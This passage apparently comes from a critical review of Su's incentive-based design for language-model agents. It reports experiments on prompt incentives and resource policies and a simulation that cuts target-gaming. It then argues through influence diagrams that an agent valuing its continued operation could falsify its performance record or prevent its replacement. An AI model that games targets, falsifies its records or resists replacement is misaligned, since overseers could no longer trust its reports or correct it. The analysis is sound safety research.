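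He tested part of the idea in 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks. Describing an incentive in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that changed the resources available to the models raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This improvement may show only that more resources help. To show that a model responds to an incentive, a researcher would have to change the promised reward while keeping the model's current resources the same.

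In a separate simulation, Su's complete system reduced the rate at which agents gamed their targets from 33.3% to 11.5%. The simulator specifies how agents respond to incentives, so this result doesn't show that real language models would respond the same way.

The older analysis also reveals a risk in the proposal. If an agent values its future resources and continued operation, the diagram contains the path action → performance record → future resources → utility. The criterion then allows an instrumental control incentive on both the record and the resources. The agent could act on that incentive by doing good work, falsifying its record or preventing its replacement. Su recognises that his design has to limit gaming and self-preservation, and an influence diagram would be a natural way to check which of these options the agent still has.
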